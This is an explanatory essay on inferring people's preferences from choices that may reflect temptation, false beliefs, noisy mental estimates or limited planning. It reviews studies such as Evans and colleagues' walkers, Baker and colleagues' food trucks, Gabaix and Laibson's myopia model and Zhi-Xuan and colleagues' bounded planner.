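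This view differs most clearly from the random-noise view when the same person chooses lunch three times. She eats at a branch of the donut chain twice and takes Beth's detour to the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers from the majority of her choices that she prefers the donut chain, treats the detour as noise and makes very uncertain predictions about what she will do next. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that she prefers the cafe, because it can explain the detour as a way to avoid temptation. This isn't much above even odds, but it rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise.

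### How people explained the same walks

Because Alice and Beth are invented, there is no record of what they wanted. Evans and colleagues therefore compared the model with human judges, reasoning that people are experienced at working out what others want in everyday situations like these.

In their first experiment, 120 participants saw two episodes suggesting that the walker preferred the cafe, then saw either Alice's or Beth's walk. They knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and both groups rated temptation the best explanation, with Alice giving in to it and Beth avoiding it. The alternatives included a wish for variety and, in Beth's case, a liking for long walks. But the set-up had already excluded false beliefs and made a preference for donuts unlikely, so the result shows that people accept temptation as an explanation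 when its main rivals are weak.

The second experiment removed those restrictions. Participants (31 for Alice and 40 for Beth) saw one walk, with no earlier episodes and no assurance that the walker knew which shops were open, and wrote their own explanations. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other. Few answers fell into "other", and the same three categories scored highest for the model and the participants. Some participants mentioned temptation without prompting, including one who wrote of Alice that "the temptation was too much to fight". But false beliefs and plain preferences, such as not knowing about the nearer donut shop or liking the other one more, rated higher than temptation for both the participants and the model. Temptation rated lower in the model because it produces these walks only within a narrow range of utilities, so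 the walks have a low average probability under that explanation.

The third experiment used the three lunches. Of 50 participants, 54% inferred a preference for the cafe, close to the model's 0.59. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points, which is about one standard error for 50 yes-or-no answers. A 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide, so the data are compatible with an even split. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply count choices, because a large majority should then have picked donuts.

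As in the maze and food-truck studies, agreement with human judges doesn't show that the judges are right. Evans and colleagues list alternatives to human judgement and more realistic situations as priorities for further work.

### False beliefs about what is out there

The food-truck study by Baker and colleagues left temptation out and examined false beliefs more closely. Its model watches a person in a POMDP and follows three steps. What she can see depends on where she stands, what she believes depends on what she has seen and on her prior belief, and what she does depends on her beliefs and desires. For a single action, the posterior is

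P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The softmax choice rule supplies the first factor.

In the first experiment, which included the student's walk past the Korean truck, 16 participants rated his desire for each kind of food and his initial belief about the hidden parking space, both on seven-point scales. The model's high correlation with the desire ratings (0.91) comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as whether the student looked round the corner and whether he came back. Within each type, the model's finer predictions had essentially no relation to people's desire ratings, but some relation to their belief ratings (a partial correlation of 0.28). The model therefore explains well how people interpret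 the broad course of a walk, but less well how they respond to its details.

The second experiment was harder because participants had to reason about the walker's mind to work out where the food carts were. There were three carts, Afghan, Burmese and Colombian, and participants didn't know which was in the north, which in the west and which in the east. They knew that the walker liked Afghan food best and Colombian least, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. They saw only his path. In one scenario he looks at the northern cart, walks west, then returns north to eat. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west. On this interpretation, he passed up his second choice to look for his favourite, found it closed and came back.

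Baker and colleagues analysed 176 people's judgements of 19 such paths. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the average judgements. The correlation fell to 0.63 for a version in which the walker already knew where everything was, and to 0.46 for one in which walking took no effort. A model based on motion cues had matched the full model on beliefs in the first experiment, but its correlation was only 0.61 in this one, even with 48 fitted weights. This makes it much less likely that people rely only on simple associations between movements and mental states.

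Inferring beliefs and desires jointly takes a lot of computation, so it is tempting to simplify. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) applies the same kind of inference to language about belief, but assumes that the person knows the environment perfectly. This makes inference much easier because the observer only has to infer the person's goal and the history of the world. However, the model can no longer attribute a mistake to a false belief.

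Baker and colleagues also give a reason for caution about their own approach. People probably walk towards food fairly efficiently, so observers who assume rational planning will often be right. But observers may make the same assumption where people plan badly, such as in decisions about money or risk. If so, they will invent false beliefs or odd desires to explain actions that had some other cause.

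### False beliefs about how things work

A person can know exactly where everything is and still make mistakes because she misunderstands what her actions do, as people often do when learning to steer on ice or control a robot arm. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer such beliefs from a user's actions. They assume her actions are close to optimal given how she thinks the world responds, so they replace the true transition probabilities in Bellman's equation with the ones she believes. For each candidate set of beliefs, they use the softmax choice rule to predict what she would probably do, then look for the set that makes her recorded actions most likely.

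The user first performs tasks whose goals are given to the program. This is necessary because many wrong beliefs can explain the same behaviour. With a single task, the program could infer that she thinks every button takes her straight to the target, which would make any sequence of presses look sensible. Reddy and colleagues reduce this problem by using several tasks with different targets. They also sometimes assume that she expects only outcomes that some real action could produce, though she may be wrong about which button produces them.

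The method worked well in simulations, where Reddy and colleagues could check its answers. One simulated user thought that the arrow keys set the speed of a moving point and that the point had no inertia, but the keys actually controlled acceleration. She kept overshooting the target or leaving the screen. The method recovered both of her false beliefs. In another simulation, the user had mixed up the controls on a seven-by-seven grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that she understood the controls, inferred the wrong goals. When Reddy and colleagues first learned her beliefs from known tasks and then inferred her goals on new ones, they recovered the goals accurately. A method that learned goals and beliefs at the same time beat chance but did much worse. Evans and colleagues also infer both at once, but their examples have only a handful of restaurants and a few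 kinds of bias, so there are far fewer combinations to distinguish.

Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The best explanation of the players' actions was that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. To help a player, the program used this finding to calculate where she expected each key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that outcome under the real physics, so it did not need information about where she wanted to land.

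Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. With help, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (F(1, 11) = 109.58 and 126.33, both p < 0.0001). Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" was 5.25 on a seven-point scale with help and 2.75 without. With help, they also made 84 control changes a minute instead of 18, and the craft moved 30% more slowly.

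This is good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs. The study compared the assistance only with no assistance, and a slower craft would also be easier to fly for someone who understood the physics but reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues recognise a related possibility, that people may know the real physics but use a simpler model because they can't plan with the real one. The theory allows help to be tailored to each person, but the program assisted each player with a model trained on earlier players' unassisted rounds. A model trained on the player's own rounds turned out to be the same. The players seem to have shared one kind of error, so the experiment did not test whether the method can distinguish between people with different errors.

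### The objection that someone has to write in each bias

Each of these models contains only the errors its designer thought of. Evans and colleagues included false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, while the food-truck model cannot represent temptation. If a person errs in some other way, the observer's more elaborate model is still misspecified.

Even a familiar error such as giving in to temptation can be written in more than one way. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* models it as a conflict between a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one, each with its own rewards and discount factor. The person chooses the action a that maximises

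r₂(a) − ψ [ r₁(a*) − r₁(a) ]

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the fast and slow systems, a* is the action the fast system would take, and ψ is the effort of overriding it. In the paper's example, a donut is worth 1 to the fast system and −1 to the slow one, and a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1. For immediate consumption, the person takes the kale only if ψ is 2 or less. For tomorrow, with discount factors of 0.6 for the fast system and 0.99 for the slow one, she chooses kale if ψ is 3.3 or less. Anyone with ψ between 2 and 3.3 eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow, much as a hyperbolic discounter might.

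The two accounts differ on what counts as helping her. With hyperbolic discounting, an assistant has to decide which of her changing valuations to serve. The two-system model gives a definite answer, but only because the modeller assumes that her real interests are the slow system's rewards.

A model that includes a bias can infer preferences as badly as one that assumes rational planning if it uses the wrong version of the bias. The paper simulated people with a fast and a slow system in a small grid containing a donut and a smoothie. In one version, the fast system foresees that the slow one will overrule it later, and in the other it doesn't. The paper gave each inference method 50 walks from every possible starting point, along with the true discount factors. The rational model wrongly attributed a liking for donuts to these people, since they ate one whenever they started nearby. The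 correct two-system models attributed that liking only to the fast system. When the paper applied the model without foresight to people whose fast system had it, the inferred preferences were as wrong as those from the rational model. The opposite mismatch still gave the right order of preferences.

The problem extends beyond temptation. *What are biases, anyway?* (2021) describes an attempt to build simple examples of agents with preferences and biases. There turned out to be many ways to do it, and none seemed universal. A bias could be a false belief, a distorted valuation or a faulty step in planning. These are different kinds of mathematical object, so adding one more parameter to an existing model will not cover them all.

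The usual reply is that modellers can write these theories as probabilistic programs, short pieces of code that simulate a person making choices. General-purpose software then infers the unknowns from the choices. In the program that Evans and colleagues published, a naive planner predicts her future choices using a delay of d + 1, and changing that delay to 0 makes her sophisticated. They could also replace exact planning with a rough estimate. In one of their examples, a hiker choosing between two peaks judges the danger by imagining a few possible outcomes. If the taller peak carries a 1% risk of disaster and he imagines ten climbs, there is a 90% chance that none of them goes wrong. An observer can then explain why he chose the taller peak without assuming that he cares little about dying.

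Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, take this further with memo, a programming language for reasoning about minds. A modeller can combine its built-in terms, such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses", to describe any number of people thinking about each other. Chandra and colleagues also support the objection by pointing out that every probabilistic model of this kind so far describes a particular agent in a particular task, such as a student looking for a food truck. A language like memo makes these models quicker to write, but someone still has to write one for each new agent and task.

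*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write psychological theories as probabilistic programs, look for patterns in human data that the best theory gets wrong, and propose replacements. The system also designs new experiments and runs them online. In all three areas studied, it found theories that predicted people's responses better than the leading published ones. One area was which sequences of coin flips look random to people. After nine experiments with 359 participants, the best model had 17 parameters for the group and 6 more for each participant, while the most complex published model had 7 for the group and none for individual participants. Prystawski and colleagues removed parts of the new models and found that much of this complexity was necessary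 for a good fit.

This largely answers the complaint that alternatives are too laborious to state and compare, at least in simple laboratory tasks. It also suggests that accurate theories of human error may be much more complex than a single discount rate or a single false belief. The system ranks theories by how well they predict responses, which may not show whether a given action was a mistake. In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) find that both good and bad decisions can explain the same kind of delay. A reminder to start early would help only the people for whom delaying was a bad decision.

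## The view that biases come from noisy mental estimates

A modeller who explains mistakes by temptation or false beliefs has to write each of these errors into the model, but some biases may arise without being written in. If a person's mental estimates contain random error, she should correct for it, and the correction can make her judgements wrong in a predictable direction.

### Why a sensible correction looks like a bias

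Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go to a party in three months. On her scale the average party is a 5, and she imagines this one as a 9. She should lower that estimate, because superb parties are rare and a 9 usually comes from a fairly good party that she has imagined too favourably. If her errors and the real differences between parties both have a variance of 4, her best estimate is 7, halfway between the average and what she imagined. Correcting her estimates this way halves her average squared error, from 4 to 2.

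Whether her estimates are biased depends on which parties we average over. The parties she imagines as a 9 really are a 7 on average, so correcting to 7 is right for them. But she also imagines the parties that really are a 9 as a 9 on average, so when she corrects to 7 she undervalues them by 2 points. An observer who knows how good each party was will notice that she undervalues the best ones and overvalues the worst.

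### How vague forecasts can look like impatience

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, apply this reasoning to rewards at different delays. They assume a perfectly patient person, who cares as much about pleasure next year as about pleasure today. When she imagines an event t periods away whose true value is u, she gets a signal

s = u + ε

where ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σₜ². Her prior for events of this kind is a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean μ and variance σᵤ². If the error is Gaussian too, Bayes' rule gives

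P(u | s) ∝ exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σᵤ²) × exp(−(s − u)² / 2σₜ²)

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, whose mean lies at its peak. To find the peak, we take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

(μ − u) / σᵤ² + (s − u) / σₜ² = 0

This rearranges to

posterior mean = μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + σₜ²/σᵤ²)

So she starts at her prior mean and moves a fraction D(t) of the way towards the signal. Gabaix and Laibson's key assumption is that distant events are harder to imagine, so the error grows with the delay. If its variance grows in proportion to the delay, σₜ² = σ²t, then

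D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt), where α = σ²/σᵤ²

If μ is zero, she values an event worth u at D(t)u on average, because the errors in the signal cancel out. Evans and colleagues used the same hyperbolic formula for temptation, with k in place of α, but here she cares about the future as much as the present.

Her choices can also reverse. Let α be 0.1 and μ be 0, and suppose she can have a reward worth 60 now or one worth 100 in ten periods. She can judge the immediate reward exactly, but on average she values the later one at 100/2 = 50, so she takes the 60. If both rewards are 30 periods further off, she values them on average at 60/4 = 15 and 100/5 = 20, so she prefers to wait for the larger one. Her estimates of the two rewards are about equally noisy when both are far away. Once the smaller reward is available, she switches to it because she can judge it exactly, while her estimate of the larger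 one is still noisy.

Gabaix and Laibson compare her to a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving now has a value of −2 and hitting the pothole has a value of −4, but most potholes are small. If the driver's prior has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, and the error in the driver's perception has a variance of 9, the driver's average estimate of the value of hitting the pothole is −1 + 0.1 × (−3) = −1.3. That seems better than swerving, so the driver carries on and hits the pothole. This was a mistake given the pothole's actual size, but it was the best choice given what the driver could see. It doesn't show that the driver didn't care about an impact a few seconds away.

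### Information or commitment

Gabaix and Laibson prove that an economist who fits a standard discounting model with Gaussian noise to this person's choices will recover D(t) and mistake it for her attitude to time. We therefore can't tell from her choices between earlier and later rewards whether she is impatient or has vague forecasts, but we might be able to tell from her attitude to being bound in advance. Beth, the sophisticated walker, took a longer route to avoid being tempted by the donut shop. A patient person with vague forecasts has no reason to bind herself like this, because she expects to know more when the time comes and would only be preventing herself from using that knowledge. Binding her to wait for the 100 would have gained her 40, but only someone who already knew the true values could have told her that.

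Naive people like Alice don't ask to be bound either, so a refusal of commitment is evidence only against sophisticated temptation.

Better information can separate the remaining two. It doesn't help Alice, who already knows how she will feel after the donut. For someone with vague forecasts, better information about the later reward reduces the error. If it halves α in the example, the 100 seems worth 67 and the person waits for it. Gabaix and Laibson cite several findings that fit this prediction. In an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, people who had an hour to think before dividing a task between now and later chose more patiently, with a difference of 16 percentage points in their measured discount rate. When Liebman and Luttmer taught older workers how much their Social Security payments would rise if they retired later, labour supply rose by four percentage points over the next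 year. Monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly discounted at all when the same trade-off took the form of foraging. The experiment with the hour's wait is weaker evidence than the Social Security study, because the wait might also let a temptation pass.

An assistant therefore needs to know why its user keeps taking the smaller, earlier reward. If her forecasts are vague, it should describe the later reward in concrete terms. If she gives in to temptations that she regrets, it should offer her a way to commit herself in advance, such as blocking a website until the evening. A block would harm the person with vague forecasts by taking away her freedom to act on what she learns, and the smoker who wants to quit would learn nothing new from a lecture on lung disease. If the assistant can't tell which problem its user has, it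 could try giving her information first, since that takes little effort and leaves every option open. Her response would also be evidence about the cause.

### Why people refuse small bets

The same correction may explain some attitudes to risk. Many people turn down small bets that are slightly better than fair. The traditional explanation, that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, fits these refusals poorly because a few dollars barely change anyone's wealth. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that if utility diminished fast enough to explain them, people would also refuse extremely favourable larger bets.

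Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, attribute people's refusals of small gambles to noise in the way the brain represents numbers. When people judge at a glance which of two clouds of dots has more, their accuracy depends on the ratio of the two numbers, so 100 against 120 is about as hard as 10 against 12. Khaw and colleagues propose that people use the same rough sense of size when they judge a gamble without calculating, though not that anyone would choose $20 over $22.

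In their model, an amount of money X produces a mental signal with mean ln X and variance ν². If the logarithms of the amounts on offer have a prior variance of σ², the person should give the signal a weight of

w = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

which plays the same part as D(t) did for delays. Suppose she can have an amount C for certain or a probability p of winning X. She gambles if p times her estimate of X is more than her estimate of C, which means that

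signal for X − signal for C > ln(1/p) / w

The left side is ln(X/C) on average, so she is equally likely to accept and to refuse when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/w)

A bet is fair when X/C equals 1/p, but she demands a higher ratio because w is less than 1. If w = 0.91, a prize twice the certain amount typically seems only 1.88 times as large, so an even chance of winning it seems worth less than the certain amount. The prize has to be 2.14 times the certain amount, which makes the bet 7% better than fair. This matches a participant in a 1951 experiment, whose choices Khaw and colleagues reanalysed. He or she needed a prize of about 10.7 cents before risking 5 cents. The percentage is the same for cents and dollars, whereas a smooth utility function implies that it shrinks towards zero as the stakes get smaller.

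For losses, the same error makes people seek risk. An even chance of losing $10 seems less bad than a certain loss of $5, so they gamble. Kahneman and Tversky reported this reversal in 1979, and it follows from noisy estimates without any further assumption.

Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 students at Columbia University, each of whom made several hundred choices. Each choice was between a certain amount, ranging from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of winning up to four times as much. The researchers used awkward numbers so that the students would judge instead of calculate. The model predicts that choices depend only on the ratio of the two amounts. This was close to true, except at $31.40, where the students responded less to the size of the prize.

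The closest competitor was the softmax choice rule combined with a curved utility function for winnings. The data favoured the noisy-number model by more than 10²⁶ to 1, but this ratio only compares the two models and doesn't show that either is right. Students whose choices were more random also tended to be more averse to small risks, and other researchers replicated this result. The noisy-number model implies this link because greater noise increases both. The link is harder to explain with the softmax choice rule, which has separate parameters for randomness and risk aversion and so doesn't require them to go together.

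### Probabilities, mental samples and anchors

People also treat different probabilities as more alike than they are. They overestimate the chance of unlikely events and underestimate the chance of likely ones, and they value lottery tickets as if long odds were shorter and good odds worse. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, suggest that in all these cases

average answer = λ × correct answer + (1 − λ) × d

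where d is the answer someone would give without thinking, and λ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as cognitive noise increases. For probabilities, d is often near 50%. Enke and Graeber illustrate this with a remark by Barack Obama in April 2011. Intelligence officers had given him estimates from 30% to 95% of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, and he replied, "This is 50:50." On their reading, he meant that he didn't know.

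The noise may arise because people judge a probability by calling a few cases to mind. In Enke and Graeber's model, the signal has the same mathematical form as the number of successes in N random samples. Suppose a person's prior counts for as much as two samples, one success and one failure. Her average answer then depends on N as follows.

| Mental samples | λ | Average answer if the truth is 10% | Average answer if the truth is 90% |
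|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 30% | 70% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 18% | 82% |
| 98 | 0.98 | 11% | 89% |

People who don't correct for sampling can also make the opposite error. The hiker who imagines ten safe climbs will ignore a 1% risk of disaster if he takes them at face value. If he combines them with the two-sample prior, he puts the risk at 1 in 12, or about 8%, and may stay at home. A theorist who explains a bias by sampling therefore has to say how people use their samples as well as how many they take.

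Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number. Enke and Graeber point out that their formula is compatible with it, since someone who starts at d and samples little will not move far enough. But Tversky and Kahneman found anchoring even when the starting number came from a wheel of fortune. The median estimate of the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was 25% among participants whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. The wheel's number is not evidence about the United Nations, so it doesn't belong in anyone's prior. To explain this result, a sampling theory needs the further assumption that an irrelevant number can influence where people start looking for an answer.

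Enke and Graeber measured the noise by asking people how much they doubted their own answers. Participants said what a lottery ticket was worth to them, then how likely it was that its true worth to them lay within 50 cents of that figure. Their cognitive uncertainty is the probability that it lay outside that range. Participants reported some uncertainty about 83% of their valuations. Those who were more uncertain also gave more variable answers when asked the same question again, although the correlation was modest (0.27).

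In this experiment with 500 participants, uncertain people responded much less to the odds. When the chance of winning rose by 10 percentage points, people who reported no uncertainty raised their valuation by about 7% of the prize, while people who were 50% uncertain raised it by about 4%. Another 500 participants saw coloured balls drawn from one of two bags and estimated the probability that they came from each bag. More uncertain participants gave answers closer to 50% and gave less weight to how likely each bag had been beforehand. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) explain that, in this model, people who have difficulty applying Bayes' rule may rely more on their mental default.

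This could partly explain why Tversky and Kahneman's participants ignored the mix of engineers and lawyers once they had read about Dick, since the description made the problem harder.

Enke and Graeber also made the problems harder by replacing some of the percentages with arithmetic expressions, so that a 10% chance of winning became a (7 × 6/2 − 11)% chance. Participants became more uncertain, and their answers moved closer to the middle. This is evidence that difficulty causes the pull toward the middle, which the correlations alone could not establish. It doesn't show that people correct for noise in the best way, because their average answers would be the same if they answered correctly with probability λ and otherwise guessed at random around d. Enke and Graeber accept both interpretations.

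### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

If noise pulls valuations towards a middling default, it should affect long delays differently from short ones. Suppose someone would, on reflection, value $100 in one year at $80 now and $100 in seven years at $21. With λ = 0.5 and a default of $50, her average answers are $65 and about $35, so she looks too impatient over one year and too patient over seven. In Gabaix and Laibson's model with μ = 0, by contrast, more noise makes people look more impatient at every delay.

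In *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber (2022) asked people to choose between restaurant vouchers valid at different dates, and in other experiments between hypothetical sums of money. More uncertain people looked more impatient over short delays and less impatient over very long ones. As delays grew longer, impatience fell five times as much when people reported some uncertainty as when they reported none. Uncertain participants were also twice as likely to change a decision to follow professional economists' advice, which suggests that many people know when they need help.

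In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) asked 500 participants to value two kinds of payment, in random order. Some were delayed, such as $50 in 12 months. Others were immediate but "shrunk" repeatedly, such as $50 shrunk 12 times by 4% each time. The correct value of that immediate payment is 50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64, and any other valuation can only lose money. Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. This is the hyperbolic pattern, and it was about as strong as with real delays. Economists often summarise such data with a measure of present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards, where 1 means no bias. The shrinking payments produced a value of 0.85, even though all of them were immediate.

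These results show that difficulty can produce hyperbolic choices in people who have no special attachment to the present. They also suggest that such choices don't depend on vague forecasts of the future, since the shrinking payments required only arithmetic. But the correlation between a person's errors on the two kinds of question was 0.34, so much of the variation in how people treat real delays may have other causes. Money is also a worse test of temptation than a donut or a cigarette.

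Some impatience does seem to depend on the present. Many people are less willing to wait a month if the month begins today than if it begins next year. Enke and Graeber correctly predicted that cognitive uncertainty would be unrelated to this difference, because the wait is equally long in both cases. They conclude that noise and present bias explain different parts of impatience. An assistant's user could easily have both problems, so information alone might help her with pension decisions but not with smoking.

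### Demand for commitment, and the choice of the prior

Some people do choose to restrict their own future choices, which a patient person with vague forecasts would never do. Gabaix and Laibson reply that demand for such commitments is weak. In most experiments people will pay little or nothing for them, and outside the laboratory few people use services such as website blockers. Noise could explain part of even this demand, since someone who answers partly at random will sometimes agree to a restriction she doesn't want. Enke and Graeber cite work by Carrera and colleagues that identifies noise as one of the causes. Noise is much harder to use as an explanation for why someone would pay for a website blocker month after month. Gabaix and Laibson do not try to explain this with noise, since they expect people to have both vague forecasts and present bias.

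The other objection is that the modeller is free to choose the prior mean, μ. The reversal between 60 and 100 depended on μ being 0. If μ is 50, the reward worth 100 in ten periods seems worth 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 75, and she waits for it from the start. With these numbers, she takes the 60 only if μ is below 20. A prior mean of 50 also makes small pleasures look better from a distance, so a reward worth 20 now would seem worth 35 if it were ten periods away. Gabaix and Laibson argue that μ will often be near zero, because good and bad experiences are both common and because even a pleasant event takes time away from others. Enke and Graeber think the model needs fairly strong assumptions about priors to produce falling impatience.

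The noise is just as flexible. For any discount curve D(t) that falls from 1 towards 0, a modeller can choose

σₜ² = σᵤ² (1/D(t) − 1)

and reproduce the curve exactly. To obtain the constant discounting of a standard MDP, the variance of the error would have to grow exponentially with the delay, which Gabaix and Laibson call a heroic assumption. But a modeller who didn't mind making it could explain a perfectly consistent, impatient person as a patient one with strange noise.

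Independent measurements can limit this freedom. Researchers can estimate the noise from how much a person's answers vary when a question is repeated, or from how well she compares numbers, and use that to predict her biases. They can also try to shift the prior. Enke and Graeber say they have no theory of what determines the default answer, but an earlier version of their paper includes experiments that changed it directly. In dot-counting studies, people overestimate small clouds of dots and underestimate large ones, and Khaw and colleagues note that the number at which overestimation turns into underestimation depends on the range of clouds in the experiment. We would expect this if people learn their prior from what they have seen. The experimenter chooses that range and so knows roughly what the prior should be. But no one has a record of the experiences that formed a person's expectations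 about the pleasures she hopes for next year, so the modeller has to assume a value for μ or infer it from the same choices the model is meant to explain.

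## The view that people plan only as far as they can afford

A woman who locks herself out of her house knows that the door needs a key, and she wants to get back in that evening. She leaves without the key because she is thinking about how to catch her bus and doesn't think as far ahead as coming home. Her mistake doesn't come from temptation or from noise in her estimate of what a key is worth.

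Nobody can consider every possible plan. Someone who can go in four directions at each step has about a trillion possible 20-step routes. People can instead search a little way ahead, carry out the most promising partial plan, and plan again from there. This usually works, because a later plan can correct an earlier one, but it fails when an early step can't be undone, such as shutting the door. On this view, people's mistakes show where their search stopped. For example, everything the woman did makes sense if she planned only as far as catching the bus.

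### How much thinking is worth doing

Resource rationality, the hypothesis that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, needs a measure of good use. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) scores a strategy by the expected utility of its result minus the expected cost of the thinking. For planning, *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) simplifies this to

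expected reward − λ × N

where N is the number of planning operations and λ is the cost of each one. Suppose that every step offers two options and that considering one possible state takes one operation. Looking one step ahead then takes 2 operations, two steps take 2 + 4 = 6, and three take 14. With made-up values for the resulting plans, the scores are as follows.

| Steps ahead | Operations | Expected reward | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 |
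|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 15 | 8 | −13 |

The best depth is two steps when thinking is cheap and one step when it is expensive.

This criterion is more specific than the claim that people have limits. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, complain that researchers often use the term "bounded rationality" without specifying the limits or how they constrain performance. Infinitely many ways of thinking are compatible with such a vague claim. Suppose someone always looks one step ahead. A modeller who only assumes a limit can do no more than record a depth of one. The criterion implies that the person is right to stop there if λ is 2 but is making a mistake if λ is 0.5, since a second step would gain her 2 units. It also predicts that she will look further when more is at stake. If every plan in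 the table were worth three times as much, two steps would be best even at λ = 2.

Lieder and Griffiths took the idea from artificial intelligence, where a program is "bounded-optimal" for a machine if no other program the machine could run would perform better. In the late 1980s, Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* already discussed how to balance the benefits of further computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. Real minds can't be perfectly rational, but they can always be bounded-optimal, because that standard compares them only with what they could have done.

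### A planner that stops early

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a bounded planner that an observer can use to infer an agent's goals. In its main example, an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once.

The planner uses a version of A* search, a standard method for finding routes. For each state s that it could explore next, A* adds the cost c(s) of getting there to an estimate h(s) of the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest total, f(s) = c(s) + h(s). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made the choice random:

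P(explore s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

If two states have totals of 10 and 11, the planner prefers the better one by odds of about 7 to 1 when γ = 0.5 and 22,000 to 1 when γ = 0.1. The formula is the softmax choice rule again, but it now adds randomness to the planning instead of the actions.

Before each search, the planner draws a budget, the number of states it may explore, from a negative binomial distribution. It is as if the planner tossed a biased coin after each state, with probability q of heads, and stopped searching at the r-th tails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used r = 2 and q = 0.95 in their simulations, which gives an average budget of 38 states. The budget is below 10 about 10% of the time and above 100 about 3% of the time.

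When the budget runs out, the planner follows the route to the last state it selected. It searches again only if it reaches the end of that route or a state the plan did not cover.

Short searches can lead to mistakes in the maze because the distance estimate ignores locked doors. A square next to the gem looks promising even if a locked door is in the way. An agent that searches far enough ahead sees that it will have no key left for that door and tries another route. An agent that stops searching sooner may use its only key on a door that leads to another locked door.

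Such a mistake can last for many steps without being improbable, because one search that ended too soon can produce all the wrong steps. Under the softmax choice rule, each wrong step would have to be a separate slip.

The bounded planner is not resource-rational in the strict sense, because its budget is random and doesn't depend on the stakes or on how useful further thought would be. An observer can use the planner to explain a failed plan as the result of a short search, but would need an estimate of λ to say whether the person should have searched longer.

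### Inferring the goal as the actions arrive

To infer a goal exactly, an observer would have to consider every partial plan the person might have had at every moment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate this with Sequential Inverse Plan Search, an algorithm that keeps a limited set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. In the maze, it might start with ten equally weighted hypotheses for each of the three gems.

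Each time the person moves, every hypothesis predicts where she should now be. The algorithm multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that prediction, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The total weight of the hypotheses that share a goal is the estimated posterior for that goal. The algorithm does no further planning for a hypothesis until its plan runs out, then extends the plan with another short search, as the person would.

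After a while, a few hypotheses may hold nearly all the weight. The algorithm then copies the likely ones, drops most of the unlikely ones, and tries to revise some of those that remain. One kind of revision substitutes a goal close to where the person is now, so a gem that seemed unlikely earlier can be considered again. Another goes back to about the point where the predicted path diverged from the real one and plans again from there.

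Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes the value of states for each possible goal before interpreting any actions, then applies the softmax choice rule. They used four simulated tasks: driving a taxi, solving the gem puzzle, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacking a computer network. The network task has 20 possible goals and about 10³⁰ states. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions, and its average computing time per action.

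| Task | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | The same, with the path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Word spelling | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Network attack | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

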